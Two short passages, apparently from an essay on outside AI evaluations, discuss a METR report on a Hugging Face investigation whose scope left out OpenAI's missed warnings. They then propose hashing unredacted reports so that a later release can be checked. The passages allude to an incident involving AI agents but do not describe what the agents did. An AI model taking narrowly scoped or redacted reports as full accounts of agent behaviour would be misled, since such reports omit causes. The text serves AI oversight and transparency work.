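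Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but they may not be able to tell that its scope was narrow. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could quote the agents at length, but the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's missed warnings and the causes in training. If METR had not disclosed this, its 91-page report would have looked complete. Readers of any outside assessment should check what the evaluators agreed not to examine and who chose the transcripts before they look at the redactions.

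An evaluator can easily make heavy redaction more acceptable by publishing a hash of its unredacted report on the day it releases the public version, and depositing the full text with a regulator or a second evaluator. The hash doesn't reveal the report's contents. If the company agrees to release the full text after, say, two years, when the methods in it no longer need to be hidden, anyone can use the hash to check that nobody has changed it.
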